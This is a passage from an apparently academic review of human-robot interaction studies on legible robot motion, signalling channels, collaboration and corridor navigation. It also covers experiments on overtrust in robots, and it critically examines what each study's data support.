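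Kebüde and colleagues then built these cues into videos of a simulated arm and showed all 96 videos to each of 30 viewers, who stopped each video when they felt sure. The score was the share of the video that a viewer needed, so lower was better, and a wrong guess counted as needing the whole video. The average was 0.53 with no cues, 0.63 with exaggeration alone and 0.44 with all four cues together. When exaggeration was paired with a reach that took longer or a hand that opened earlier, the averages were about 0.6, still worse than with no cues. Only pairing it with a change of grip gave a better average than no cues, at 0.49.

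The camera may explain part of this. The simulated arm always bent sideways, and viewers saw it from one angle on a flat screen, with little sense of depth. Kebüde and colleagues doubt that exaggeration suits videos, and Nikolaidis and colleagues had designed their viewpoint-based planner to address the same difficulty. The type of robot matters as well. In *Evaluating intent-expressive robot arm motion*, Bodden, Rakita and colleagues (2016) compared several ways of generating arm motion and found that their relative merits depended on the arm's design and the measure of success. According to Kebüde and colleagues, that work also showed that simple, straight motions can be as expressive as exaggerated ones, depending on how human-like the robot is.

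These results conflict less than they seem to. Exaggeration helped in the original tests, where there were two goals, no other objects on the table, and a camera that showed the bend clearly. Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues note in *Through the Clutter* that researchers had mostly tested legible arm motion in uncluttered scenes like these. The advantage shrinks or reverses when there are ten cups in a row or when the viewer can't see the bend clearly. It also disappears when the goal is already obvious, so the policy in *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* shifts between legible and efficient motion depending on the scene's layout.

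### Whether legibility scores match human guesses

Researchers usually test a new planner by generating one path with it and another with a rival method, then asking people to guess the goal. The new planner may outperform its rival only on the path its inventors chose, and comparing ten methods in pairs would take 45 experiments. In *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) instead designed a set of paths by hand, asked people to guess the goals, and then calculated how each of ten published methods would have scored the same paths.

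In the first data set, 640 people watched videos of a real Franka Emika arm picking up one of three objects. There were eight paths, one of them deliberately misleading, and each viewer saw the first quarter of one path, then half, three quarters and all of it. The correlations between the methods' scores and the share of people who guessed correctly were mostly around 0.5 in size. A score with a correlation of 0.5 ranks the clips in roughly the same order as people's accuracy does, with many exceptions. Some of the agreement probably arises because people guess better the more of a path they have seen, so any score that rises as the arm gets closer to its target will partly match their accuracy. The methods that subtract points for length had negative correlations because their scores fall as more of the path is shown.

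One method did much better than the others, but its calculation includes human guesses, which are what a planner is supposed to predict. The next best, a measure from Bodden and colleagues, compares the hand's direction of movement with the direction of the goal. This fits what Zhao's group saw with Baxter. Wallkotter and colleagues used each method with its published settings, so tuning might have improved the results.

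Their second data set came from 102 people who watched the first half of two simulated reaches, filmed from one of three angles. The angle changed how often people guessed correctly, yet most of the methods ignore it and give a path the same score from every angle. Dragan and Srinivasa's score rated the straight path as more legible, although people guessed better from the other. This is a single error, since there were only two paths, and in the first data set the same score did about as well as its rivals. Still, such scores correlate moderately with how well people guess, so an engineer who relies on one without asking any viewers may misjudge how legible a motion is.

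### Being surer without being right more often

Most studies of robot arms test whether people can predict which object the robot will take. In *Expressing Thought*, Takayama, Dooley and Ju (2011) instead asked whether people could tell what a robot was trying to do at all. They worried that robots stand still while computing a plan and then move suddenly. They report that even robotics researchers have mistaken a computing robot for an idle one and narrowly avoided its swinging arm.

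Pixar animator Dooley made four animated scenes of the PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms: opening a door, delivering a drink, ushering someone into a room, and asking for help to plug itself in. Half of the 273 viewers saw versions in which the robot showed forethought. It looked towards where it was about to turn, shifted slightly or, at the door, studied the handle and scratched its head. The other viewers saw only the movements the task required. Everyone described what the robot was trying to do and rated how sure they were.

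Forethought raised viewers' confidence from 5.20 to 5.69 on a seven-point scale but had no significant effect on whether their descriptions were correct. Accuracy depended on the scene, with 84% of descriptions correct for the door but only 29% for the ushering. The marking was crude because a description counted as correct only if it contained one of two chosen verbs, so "showing her the way in" would have failed. The scenes also gave strong clues about the robot's aim, since there are few things a robot facing a closed door could plausibly be trying to do. Either problem could have hidden a real improvement in accuracy.

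The animated reactions at the end of each task had an even larger effect on impressions. Watchers rated a PR2 that slumped after a failure or rolled off briskly after a success 4.72 for competence and intelligence, compared with 3.86 when it did not react. That gap is nearly as large as the one between succeeding (4.74) and failing (3.86), although the reaction did not improve the robot's performance.

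Later writers have claimed more for this line of work than its accuracy data support. Cohen and colleagues cite Takayama's experiment as showing that animation-inspired motion can make a robot's actions more readable. *Animation Techniques in Human-Robot Interaction User Studies* (2018), a review of 27 articles, likewise concludes that such techniques help people understand what a robot intends to do. That may be true of other studies in the review, but Takayama's experiment supports "more readable" only in the sense that people felt surer.

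### Body motion against lights, speech and text

Cohen and colleagues' experiment with the four-legged robot Spot is the most direct comparison of implicit and explicit signals, because the same robot announced the same actions through each channel. They recruited 210 people online and made 78 clips of about ten seconds, in which Spot came to a crosswalk, turned, passed a pedestrian or started to move. Within each scenario, Spot's path stayed the same and only the signal changed. The implicit signals were body motions, such as leaning or swinging its arm towards the side of a turn, stretching forward before advancing, or bowing, crouching or sitting to let someone go first. The explicit signals were lights, a written phrase such as "TURNING LEFT", and the same phrase spoken aloud.

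Each person watched ten clips and predicted what the robot would do next, choosing from six options: a left turn, a right turn, going straight on, giving way to the pedestrian, stopping or staying put, and "other". They then rated their confidence in the prediction and their trust in the robot to move safely around people, both from 1 to 7.

| Signal | Correct predictions | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
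| None | about 14% | about 4.7 |
| Body motion | about 44% | about 4.2 |
| Lights | about 58% | not significantly different from no signal |
| Speech | about 82% | above 5.5 |
| Text | about 88% | above 5.5 |

Guessing at random among the six options would be right about 17% of the time, so people who saw no signal did no better than chance. Perhaps they expected Spot to carry on with what it was doing. They were still fairly confident, more so than the people who saw body motion, who were right three times as often. A pedestrian who sees no signal may predict something from the scene and believe it, rather than conclude that she lacks information.

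Body motion made viewers more accurate but less confident, the opposite of the effect of the PR2's forethought. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people found the cues informative but not reliable. Viewers had reason for some caution, because only 44% of the predictions from body motion were correct. That figure is not an upper limit, since the postures were a first attempt and nobody had optimised them for legibility.

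The figures for text and speech should be discounted for a different reason. "TURNING LEFT" is nearly the wording of one of the answers, so viewers of those clips had to read or listen more than infer. The researchers also enlarged the display in the videos. On a street, the same words would be smaller, perhaps on the far side of the robot, and possibly in a language the pedestrian can't read. Cohen and colleagues name noise, language and viewing position as practical obstacles, and acknowledge that online videos may make explicit signals seem more effective than they are.

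Adding a second signal that agreed with an explicit one did not make viewers more accurate, but it did make them more confident. Average confidence was highest, at about 6.1, for pairs of explicit signals that agreed. Cohen and colleagues suggest that processing several channels at once may take extra effort. A simpler explanation is that a lean or a light adds little information to a written announcement.

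Two cues can work better than one when each is vague by itself. In *Examining the legibility of humanoid robot arm movements in a pointing task* (Lúčny, Antonj and colleagues, 2025), 28 people sat with NICO, a small humanoid robot, at a table with a built-in touchscreen. NICO turned its head towards one of seven unmarked points, moved its arm 60% or 80% of the way there, or did both. Participants then touched the spot where they thought it was heading. Their guesses were closest to the target when they saw both the head turn and the arm movement. The head turn alone led to more accurate guesses than the 60% arm movement but less accurate ones than the 80% movement, and it got the fastest responses. People who saw only the arm tended to guess too far to the side, and the direction of the head corrected some of that. Even with 80% of the movement, the average miss was 85 millimetres, which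 left room for a second cue to improve accuracy.

Cohen and colleagues also showed signals that contradicted each other, such as text announcing a right turn while the body turned left. Viewers were less confident than with matching signals, and the drop was larger when body and text disagreed than when two explicit channels did. But confidence did not fall below the level for no signal, and trust declined only slightly. The researchers had expected conflict to do more damage. The result is not reassuring for safety, because at least one of the signals had to be wrong, and viewers still felt about as sure as people who had seen nothing to contradict their guess.

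Trust ratings averaged about 4.5 without a signal and a little over 5 with text or speech. None of the differences between conditions was statistically significant, although the experiment was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a fairly small effect. Correct predictions were six times as common in the best condition as in the worst, so people's stated trust in Spot evidently depended on something other than how well they could predict its behaviour.

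### From the screen to the street

Takayama and colleagues defended their use of video by citing earlier work in which people responded to live and filmed robots in much the same way. But Schreiter (2026), in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, found differences when testing the same signals online and in person on a non-humanoid mobile robot. The messages included an upcoming turn, a request for attention and an error. The signals were less legible in person, especially the LED lights, and people were less confident about what they meant. If Spot's lights also became that much less legible in person, they might lose their advantage over body motion.

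Live experiments make it harder to ask people what they believe at a given moment. Liu and colleagues stopped their simulated robot arm halfway through a reach to ask users which object it was heading for. When they moved to a physical arm with 15 participants, they dropped the question because stopping the arm would have disrupted the interaction and put people at risk, and relied instead on ratings and measures of control effort. Video remains the better tool for finding out which part of a movement changes an observer's inference.

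Researchers can learn much less from video experiments about what people do next than about what they predict. Takayama's viewers had to say how they would respond if they were the person in the clip, but viewers can easily write that they would step back even if they wouldn't. Someone standing beside a moving robot arm might step back before working out what it is reaching for, or stay put because she assumes it will stop.

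Online viewers can also give a robot more attention than people walking past one, because they know a question is coming and have little else to do. Dragan and Srinivasa gave online viewers 28 seconds for one movement of a dot, whereas the walkers in Goyal and colleagues' corridor had about four seconds and had to keep walking. Online studies also commonly discard the answers of people who fail a control question, which makes the data cleaner but removes the participants who most resemble a pedestrian looking at her phone.

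If attentive viewers cannot read a signal on a screen, distracted passers-by probably won't be able to read it either, unless the camera hid the depth or angle that made it clear. Success on a screen is weaker evidence of how a signal will do in the street. The 88% for text came from people who were watching an enlarged display and waiting for a question about it, so text on a robot on a pavement would probably do worse.

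## Experiments in which people move or work beside the robot

Unlike someone watching a video, a person working beside a robot has to act on her guess about its goal, and guessing early helps her only if it changes what she does. When the robot is in the room, researchers can measure this directly by recording when she starts her part of a job, how hard she pushes a joystick, or how abruptly she changes speed to get past the robot.

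### Starting work on an early guess

Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested legible motion this way with HERB, the two-armed robot from the original videos. Eighteen people filled tea orders with it. HERB fetched one of four coloured cups while the person gathered ingredients from bins of the matching colour, so the person couldn't start until they knew which cup HERB was reaching for. Each person did the task three times, filling four orders each time. HERB moved legibly, predictably or "functionally", meaning it reached the cup without hitting anything but might twist and turn on the way.

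The key comparison was the third order, when the two remaining cups stood close together and far from the robot. People identified the cup in a third less time with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were quicker. Legible motion made no difference on the first order, when the cups were well apart.

The earlier guesses did not significantly shorten the time people took to finish their part of the order. Video recordings showed that some people correctly identified the cup and began gathering ingredients, but then looked back at the robot to make sure, which used up some of the time they had gained. HERB was also slower than its partners, so the whole order could not have been finished sooner anyway.

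Legible motion did not score significantly higher than predictable motion on the rating scales, which covered fluency, trust, safety and more. But when people had to choose among the three kinds of motion, 12 of the 18 preferred the legible one. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in ratings.

People also rated the legible reach as at least as predictable as the direct one. Some called it "natural" or "direct", although it was a detour, and some misremembered the direct reach as heading for the wrong cup at first. Dragan and colleagues then showed videos of both reaches to 16 other people, who had no tea to make. These viewers chose the direct reach as the one they would have expected about 70% of the time. It seems that people who depend on a robot's movements to do their own job come to see whatever helps them as normal. If so, predictability ratings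 from people who have worked with the robot measure something different from viewers' ratings.

Functional motion did far worse than predictable or legible motion, partly because the researchers had deliberately picked the least legible path from a small set. One participant said the robot had "tricked me". The gap between functional and predictable motion was much larger than the gap between predictable and legible motion, so a robot that already reaches efficiently has less to gain from exaggerating its movements.

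### Showing users what the robot has understood

HERB showed its own goal, whereas the joystick-controlled arm that Liu and colleagues built has to show its guess at the user's goal, so that the user can stop steering once the guess is right.

To make its guess visible, the software compares possible movements many times a second. It calculates a clarity score for each one, based on how much more probable the movement would be from a user heading for the inferred object than from a user heading for the object most easily confused with it. It adds this to a score for getting closer to the inferred object. If the weight on clarity is zero, the software provides ordinary assistance, which heads straight for the object.

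In a simulation, 20 people steered a dot towards one of two neighbouring targets. The program paused halfway, and participants reported which target they thought it had inferred. With ordinary assistance, they were right in 54% of trials, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. A moderate weight on clarity raised this to 96%, and doubling the weight raised it to 99%.

Another 15 people used a real arm to reach for one of two small boxes 8 centimetres apart, five times with each kind of assistance. Legible assistance reduced their average joystick input by 27% but lengthened the average reach from 9.91 seconds to 11.13. If input is averaged over each reach, as it was in the simulation, total input per reach fell by only about 18%, because the reaches took longer. The tea experiment could not have shown such a delay, because its designers gave all three kinds of motion the same duration.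 HERB moved faster along the longer path, while Liu's arm had a speed limit of 5 centimetres a second.

Liu and colleagues argue that people with motor impairments would gladly take a second longer if it meant less effort. That is plausible, but the participants never had to choose between saving time and saving effort. They rated legible assistance much higher for intuitiveness (8.3 out of 10, compared with 5.1) and for the quality of the collaboration (8.2, compared with 5.3). Unlike in most of the other experiments, the questionnaire answers matched the participants' behaviour.

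In the simulation, doubling the weight given to clarity made the motion seem more intuitive but did not improve ratings of collaboration, and some people found the robot too assertive.

The experiments also left out cases where the software is confident but wrong. Legible motion should expose such an error sooner. But when the software is confident and the arm is close to an object, the user's input counts for as little as a fifth of the combined movement. A user might see at once that the arm was going for the cup instead of the tissue and still struggle to redirect it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that legible motion could make the wrong belief harder to ignore in such cases.

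### Correcting a robot's mistakes

For *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, 60 people supervised a robot arm programmed to make mistakes. The arm had to put coloured shapes into holes of the same colour, and whenever people thought it was going wrong, they could take hold of it and push it to the right place. They believed that it was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded, but it followed a script. For half the participants, it headed for the correct hole in 75% of its 64 attempts, and for the other half, in 25%. Each half was split into three groups of ten, for whom the arm moved legibly, predictably or misleadingly.

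Legible motion had no significant effect on how often people correctly judged whether an attempt would fail, although the researchers had expected it to help. There was also no clear evidence that it made people step in sooner.

People were quicker to correct the arm when it made fewer mistakes. When both robots moved legibly, people corrected the better one after 13.6 seconds on average and the worse one after 14.8. The researchers had predicted the opposite, because they thought people would trust the better robot and so correct it late. People failed to correct only 3% of the better robot's errors, compared with 11% of the worse one's. They also interfered needlessly in 10% of the better robot's good attempts, compared with 2% of the worse one's.

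The researchers suggest that people judge a good robot more strictly than a poor one. Tiredness could also explain some of the missed errors, since a robot that fails three times in four gives its supervisor 48 errors to correct by hand. Either way, software that treats an uncorrected movement as approved would learn some of these errors as correct movements.

With only ten people in each group, the experiment might have missed a real benefit of legibility. There are also two reasons to expect the benefit to be small. First, when the arm moved legibly or predictably, it had covered at least 84% of its planned path, on average, before anyone touched it, and by that point almost any path reveals its goal. Second, in half of the planned failures, the arm put the shape down on the table near the correct hole. A path that shows the arm is heading for the red hole rather than the blue one may not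 show whether it will stop just beside the red hole.

### Which intent to signal in a corridor

Goyal and colleagues ran two studies with 45 people each in the corridor described at the start. Participants pretended to be factory workers on an inspection round. They walked to an easel at one end, put a coloured sticker on it, and walked back to do the same at the other end. The researchers told them that the robot was there to record the colours. The robot always came the other way, and a gong signalled when to set off, so that people met it head-on at every crossing. They wore helmets that a motion-capture system could track.

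In the first study, each person made six crossings with each of five controllers, in varying order:

- The destination controller signalled the far end of the corridor.
- The fixed-side controller signalled a randomly chosen passing side.
- The adaptive-side controller signalled the side the walker seemed less likely to take.
- Social Momentum reinforced the side that was already emerging.
- The plain controller signalled nothing.

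After each set of crossings, people rated the robot's competence and their own discomfort on nine-point scales. The table shows the averages Goyal and colleagues estimated and two measures they calculated from the recorded movements.

| Controller | Competence | Discomfort | Conflict-resolution time | Robot's share of the avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 s | 23% |
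| Adaptive side | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 s | 19% |
| Fixed side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 s | 18% |
| Plain | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 s | 14% |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 s | 9% |

The destination controller did worst on every measure. People rated it significantly less competent than the two controllers that adapted to them, but not significantly less competent than the plain or fixed-side ones. They found walking past it more tiring and frustrating than walking past the adaptive controllers, and they changed speed more abruptly around it than around any controller that signalled a side. One person complained that it "ignored my location".

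The robot's destination was perfectly legible, but this did not help walkers who already knew it. Signalling it probably did some harm, because a controller that rewards heading straight for the far end discourages the robot from moving aside. Most video experiments could not have uncovered this problem, because the researchers decide in advance what viewers have to infer, usually which object the robot will take, and then measure how well the motion conveys it.

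### Understanding the robot or just having room

A longer conflict-resolution time is better, because it means the person and the robot settled how to pass each other earlier. At each moment, Goyal and colleagues calculated how close the two would come if both kept their current speed and direction. They then found the point after which this predicted gap stayed above 0.8 metres, and counted the seconds from there until the two were closest. The pair settled how to pass 1.63 seconds before they were closest with Social Momentum, but at practically the last moment with the destination controller.

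The researchers interpret a longer time as a sign that the walker recognised the robot's side earlier. That may be right, but the time also depends on how the robot moves. A robot that moves aside early will score well even if the walker never looks at it, and the controllers with the longest times also did more of the avoiding. The researchers chose this measure after the study, when their direct question about legibility had shown no significant differences.

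The fixed-side controller provides the clearest evidence that signalling itself helps. It didn't adapt to the walker, and because its side was chosen at random, it followed the local convention only about half the time. Yet encounters resolved almost a second earlier than with the plain controller, and people changed speed less abruptly. But their opinion of the robot didn't improve. They rated its competence at 5.05, the same as the plain controller's, and some remarked that it hadn't adapted to them.

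Ratings rose only for the two controllers that both signalled a side and let the walker influence the choice. People may have rated the robot higher because it gave way. No controller in the study gave way without signalling, so the effects of signalling and giving way can't be separated.

A convention about which side to pass on explains little of the pattern. People and robot passed on the same side in 69% of all encounters. The figure was higher with the plain and destination controllers, at 76% and 81%, because the walkers largely determined the side. Yet encounters with these two controllers were resolved latest, and people walked most abruptly in them.

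The direct question was whether people could tell "where the robot wants to go". The robot was always heading to the other end of the corridor, whichever controller was running. People may therefore have noticed large differences in how clearly it showed which side it would pass on and still given the same answer every time.

### Passing the robot while distracted

In the second study, Goyal and colleagues distracted 45 new people as they walked the same route. The participants listened to a spoken passage through earbuds and answered comprehension questions about it on a phone. The robot ran only the plain controller, the adaptive-side controller and Social Momentum. The researchers compared the results with those of the undistracted walkers from the first study.

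The distraction roughly doubled the mental demand people reported, from 4.1 to 8.6 on a 21-point scale, and slowed them from 1.11 to 0.96 metres a second. It was not overwhelming, as 91% of them answered every comprehension question correctly.

None of the participants' ratings differed significantly between controllers, but their movements did. They changed speed less abruptly around Social Momentum than around the plain controller. They also changed speed less abruptly around the adaptive-side controller than around the plain one, but this difference was not significant. Conflict-resolution times were 2.35 seconds for Social Momentum, 1.78 for the adaptive-side controller and 0.81 for the plain one, and all the differences were significant.

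The researchers had expected signalling to help distracted people more than attentive ones. They found no evidence that distraction changed the benefit, though this doesn't show that the benefit was equal for both groups. In an exploratory analysis, Social Momentum's advantage over the plain controller was greatest for people who walked fast, who have the least time to adjust, but the overall test for an effect of walking speed was not significant.

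Goyal and colleagues suggest that distracted people respond to movement at the edge of their vision without consciously working out what the robot intends. The robot would then affect their steps in a way they couldn't report afterwards. The distracted participants' ratings were also more uniform, as if most had noticed only that the robot was fine. The questionnaire alone would have given the researchers no reason to prefer any of the three controllers.

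Another explanation is that the robot made more room. With all three controllers, encounters were settled earlier when people were distracted than when they were attentive, and people on their phones are unlikely to have understood the robot sooner. They walked more slowly, and the robot did at least as much of the avoiding as it did with attentive people. The study doesn't establish whether walkers read the robot's signal or the robot got out of their way. The difference may not matter for safety, but it matters a great deal for a claim about legibility.

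A signal's timing can matter as much as its strength. In *Goal-Expressive Movement for Social Navigation*, Taylor (2024) had a Fetch robot move between six goals in front of 32 people, with and without a distracting task. In some layouts, the robot first had to cross an area where it was hard to convey its goal. Paths that became legible later then kept people confident of the goal for longer than paths that tried to signal it from the start, whether or not people were distracted. The usual legibility score favours early signals, so in these layouts it would reward the robot for signalling where signals are least effective.

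### Students, slow robots and short sessions

The participants in these experiments were not typical of the people robots will meet. Goyal's walkers were recruited at a university, averaged 22 years old in one study and 24 in the other, and described themselves as fairly familiar with robots. The people who corrected the arm also came from a university community. The tea experiment had a wider mix of people, with ages from 18 to 61 and only five participants with a technical background, but it was the oldest of the experiments and one of the smallest.

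Participants also spent little time with the robots. A session in the corridor lasted at most 40 minutes, and in the tea experiment the robot used each kind of motion for four orders. In her thesis, Dragan expects people to need legible motion less as they adapt to a robot. She doesn't expect the need to disappear, because people still exaggerate their movements for one another when they work together, despite a lifetime of watching human motion.

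The robot's low speed may be the most serious limitation. The corridor robot moved at no more than 0.33 metres a second, the manufacturer's recommended maximum, and Goyal and colleagues think this let distracted people concentrate on their phones without fear of a collision. When the robot used Social Momentum, it and an attentive walker had settled which side to pass on by the time they were roughly 2.3 metres apart. If the robot had been travelling at 2.8 metres a second, they would have had only 0.6 seconds left before they met.

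In *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026), 32 people walked towards a robot moving at 1.4 or 2.8 metres a second, as if on a pavement. The study's questions covered comfort, smoothness, distance and speed, but not whether people could tell what the robot would do.

Workers who share a building with robots every day also ask for different signals. Fraune and Knepper, in *But Where Are You Going?!*, combine five small studies from Amazon warehouses, where robots and people move carts through the same aisles. In one, 20 workers and managers acted out encounters, some playing the robots. When they met someone head-on, the "robots" signalled like cars, flashing an imaginary blinker or waving towards the side they would take, rather than swerving early to show it. Participants also recommended that robots keep off-centre in the aisles, so that the free side would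 be obvious from a distance.

These were suggestions the workers hadn't tried. Fraune and Knepper warn that people sometimes dislike what they asked for once they experience it, but still consider legible motion worth testing in warehouses.

The workers also wanted to know each robot's destination, and one proposed a sign on the robot's back with the number of the chute it was heading for. Knowing the destination was useless in Goyal's corridor, but the two findings are compatible. The corridor had no side exits, so walkers could only choose how to pass. In the warehouse, a worker with a heavy cart may turn around to avoid passing anyone in a narrow aisle, so she needs to know where the robot is going while she can still take another route.

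## Experiments and surveys on unwarranted trust

People can predict a robot's movements correctly and still rely on it for something it does badly. To demonstrate this kind of overtrust, researchers need to know how well the robot performs the task, record what people do in response to its advice, and give them a reasonable alternative. Following poor guidance isn't overtrust when people have no other option. Few experiments on trust in robots meet all three requirements, and many collect only ratings.

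### Wrong advice from an attentive robot

In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), 80 students each worked with a Unitree Go2, a 15-kilogram robot dog, to decipher a two-word code. They took part one at a time in an outdoor area 30 metres square, where ten cubes lay hidden among bushes and building materials. Each cube showed which letters certain symbols stood for, but only five had symbols that appeared in the code. The student and the robot took turns looking for a cube, and a researcher hidden in a building steered the robot.

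For half the students, the dog was competent and found useful cubes. For the other half, it found only one useful cube and otherwise found irrelevant ones or none. Within each half, the dog was attentive to some students and inattentive to others. The attentive dog stayed close to the student while she searched. It ran about and hopped when she found a useful cube, and shook and lowered its head when she found a useless one. The inattentive dog kept its distance and didn't react.

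Afterwards, the student and the dog did nine reasoning puzzles. Each showed a grid of shapes with one missing, and four options for the missing shape. The dog went to stand beside the option it recommended, and then the student chose one. The dog was right about the first three puzzles, which were easy, and about the seventh. It was wrong about the other five. The researchers told all the students before both tasks that the robot was still in training and might make mistakes, and they gave no feedback on the answers. They counted how often students chose the same wrong answer as the dog.

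Students who had worked with a competent dog followed its wrong advice about equally often whether or not it had been attentive. Students who had worked with an incompetent dog followed its wrong advice more often if it had been attentive, and in that case they followed it about as often as students with a competent dog did.

The test of whether the effect of attentiveness depended on competence gave p = 0.035, so chance alone would produce a pattern this strong in about one experiment in 29. The direct comparison between the two incompetent dogs gave p = 0.05, so a few different answers could have moved it to either side of the conventional threshold. The "about as often" finding is also weak, because a moderate difference could easily go undetected with 80 people in four groups. The questionnaire results were much clearer, with students reporting more trust in the attentive incompetent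 dog's reliability and ability than in the inattentive one's (p < 0.001).

All four groups got the same advice on the puzzles, and most of it was wrong. The students who had worked with the inattentive, incompetent dog therefore relied on it most appropriately. Attentiveness made people's reliance match the robot's actual ability less well. So did competence in the search, since skill at finding cubes is little evidence of skill at abstract puzzles.

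The experiment has a flaw that may make the students look more gullible than they were. The attentive dog celebrated over useful cubes and drooped over useless ones, so it showed on every one of the student's turns that it could tell them apart, even if it was bad at finding useful ones. The inattentive dog never showed this. Some of the extra trust may therefore have been a sensible response to evidence of ability, although that evidence was still a poor guide to the puzzles.

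Manor and colleagues also counted only responses to wrong recommendations. Someone who ignored more of these might have ignored more of the correct ones too, so the counts can't show whether any group was better at telling good advice from bad. Nothing important depended on the answers, and the researchers acknowledge that people might behave differently when the stakes are higher.

They present the effect as useful, suggesting that a robotic arm in a warehouse could lean and look towards a worker and make cheerful gestures, which might keep the worker's trust even if the arm makes occasional errors. They consider this especially valuable for robots that are still learning. It could help if people would otherwise stop using a capable robot after one harmless mistake. But the dog gave wrong advice on five of the nine puzzles, which is more than occasional error. The same result is also a reason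 not to give cheerful gestures to any machine whose mistakes a worker needs to catch.

### How warmth comes to look like competence

Manor and colleagues explain the effect partly by what people expect from robots. People generally see a robot as a practical machine for particular jobs and don't expect it to show interest in a person. When it does, they conclude that it must be more advanced than they thought. One student said, "It sensed me, it shows how sophisticated it is". People then apply this higher opinion to tasks that have nothing to do with paying attention.

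Sympathy is the other part of the explanation. Students who liked the attentive dog compared its errors with their own, and one said that it was "trying its best". A student who thinks this way is excusing the robot's failures more than overestimating its skill. The result is similar, because errors that should have lowered her trust no longer do.

In interviews, 68% of the students who had worked with the attentive but incompetent dog expressed high trust in its abilities, compared with 30% of those whose incompetent dog had ignored them. The students did notice the bad searching. On a nine-point scale, they rated the incompetent dogs 5.5 for competence on average and the competent ones 7.0. The explanations for their trust come from what they said afterwards, and people are not always right about why they trusted something.

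An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers supports the first explanation. A simple robot resembling a desk lamp leaned and gazed towards people as they talked about their plans for the future. This raised their trust in its abilities, and they said its attentiveness implied that it could handle complex tasks. People do not seem to make the reverse inference. In another of the group's experiments, a robot that performed well gained people's confidence but did not make them feel closer to it, and the dog's competence had no significant effect on closeness either.

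A similar inference may explain why Takayama and colleagues' viewers rated the animated PR2 as more competent when it slumped after a failure.

### Following a robot through smoke

Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the best-known experiment on overtrust. Robinette, Wagner and colleagues asked volunteers, most of them college students, to follow a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. For some, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. Once the volunteers were in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the smoke alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, lit up in red and pointing with white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. They could also have left by the doorway they had come in through,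 which was marked with exit signs.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had just seen it lose its way. Smaller variations brought the total to 42 volunteers. In one, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down, but people still followed it during the alarm. Participants questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and even then some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

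Perhaps the volunteers didn't believe they were in danger. They had come to a university to take part in a study, and the researchers had supplied the robot. They may have thought the study required them to follow it, and if there was no fire, following it would do them no harm.

There is some evidence that the volunteers didn't follow the robot only because they felt safe. They didn't know the study's true purpose, smoke filled the route they had used to enter, and the alarm was going off. In the team's earlier simulations, which had no realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. If feeling safe were the only reason to follow the robot, people should have followed it at least as often in the simulations. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the simulations also lacked a physical robot and a real building.

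The researchers suspect that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. Obeying the robot is hard to distinguish from going along with the experimenters, because in either case people defer to whoever seems to be in charge. The experiment is good evidence that people may follow a robot in a staged emergency even soon after it has failed. It is much weaker evidence of what they would do in a fire they believed was real.

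In *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, Nayyar and Wagner later returned to simulation, partly because physical experiments are expensive and usually require deceiving people. They recruited 480 people online to walk through a virtual office. A robot guided each person to a meeting room, either directly or in a needless figure of eight. An emergency then began, and participants had 40 seconds to find an exit. For some, the robot led the way to an exit on the right, while for others it stayed in place and pointed to another robot further along the route. Half the participants also saw a crowd running to the left. The table shows the share who followed the robot.

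| What the robot did in the emergency | Earlier mistake | No crowd | Crowd running the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led the way | No | 75% | 45% |
| Led the way | Yes | 60% | 12% |
| Pointed to the next robot | No | 27% | 2% |
| Pointed to the next robot | Yes | 19% | 3% |

People don't always follow a robot. When the robot led the way and there was a crowd to follow instead, people were much less likely to follow the robot if it had made a mistake earlier. Without a crowd, the share who followed it dropped from 75% to 60% after a mistake, but this could be chance because each group had only about 60 people.

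How the robot guided people mattered more than whether it had made a mistake. When there was no crowd, 60% followed a robot that led the way, even though it had made a mistake earlier, while 27% followed one that pointed and had made none. The leading robot waited at the door and stopped or moved closer if the person didn't follow. This resembles the robot dog's attentiveness and may have won people over in the same way. But the leading robot also gave directions along the whole route, which is a good reason to prefer it.

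These percentages measure the robot's influence rather than overtrust. Both exits were out of sight and equally far away, so people without a crowd to watch had no better information than the robot's. The smoke experiment was a better test in this respect because people knew of a marked exit.

### A robot that contradicts a person's memory

In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues showed 176 people a video of Furhat, a robot head with an animated face, working as a family's healthcare assistant. The robot tells the user that it is 4 p.m. and time for her medication, but she remembers that she is supposed to take it at 5. Viewers had to imagine being the user and say what they would do.

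Of the 176 viewers, 113 said they would take the medication at 4, as the robot recommended, and 53 said they would wait until 5. Wang and colleagues call this a tendency towards overtrust. But the video never shows which time is correct, so it is impossible to say whether following the robot was a mistake. The viewers also had no memory of their own to compare with the robot's information. They had to choose between an electronic schedule and a fictional person's recollection, and people often misremember such things.

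The viewers' explanations are better evidence. Wang and colleagues asked viewers for the most likely reason for the mismatch. Of the 63 who blamed the user, for instance for forgetting the time, 55 said they would take the medication when the robot told them to, which was consistent with their explanation. But so did 16 of the 35 who blamed the robot and 12 of the 35 who thought someone else had changed its settings. That is 40% of the people who suspected that the robot's information was wrong. Some of them may have reasoned that an hour's difference didn't matter.

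The researchers also varied how sociable the robot was and how much it explained. The sociable robot greeted the user, recalled earlier conversations, showed empathy and gestured as it spoke. Among viewers who answered with one of the two times, 74% of those who saw the sociable robot followed its advice, compared with 62% for the unsociable robot. The difference is in the same direction as the robot dog result but is not statistically significant. Trust ratings hardly differed.

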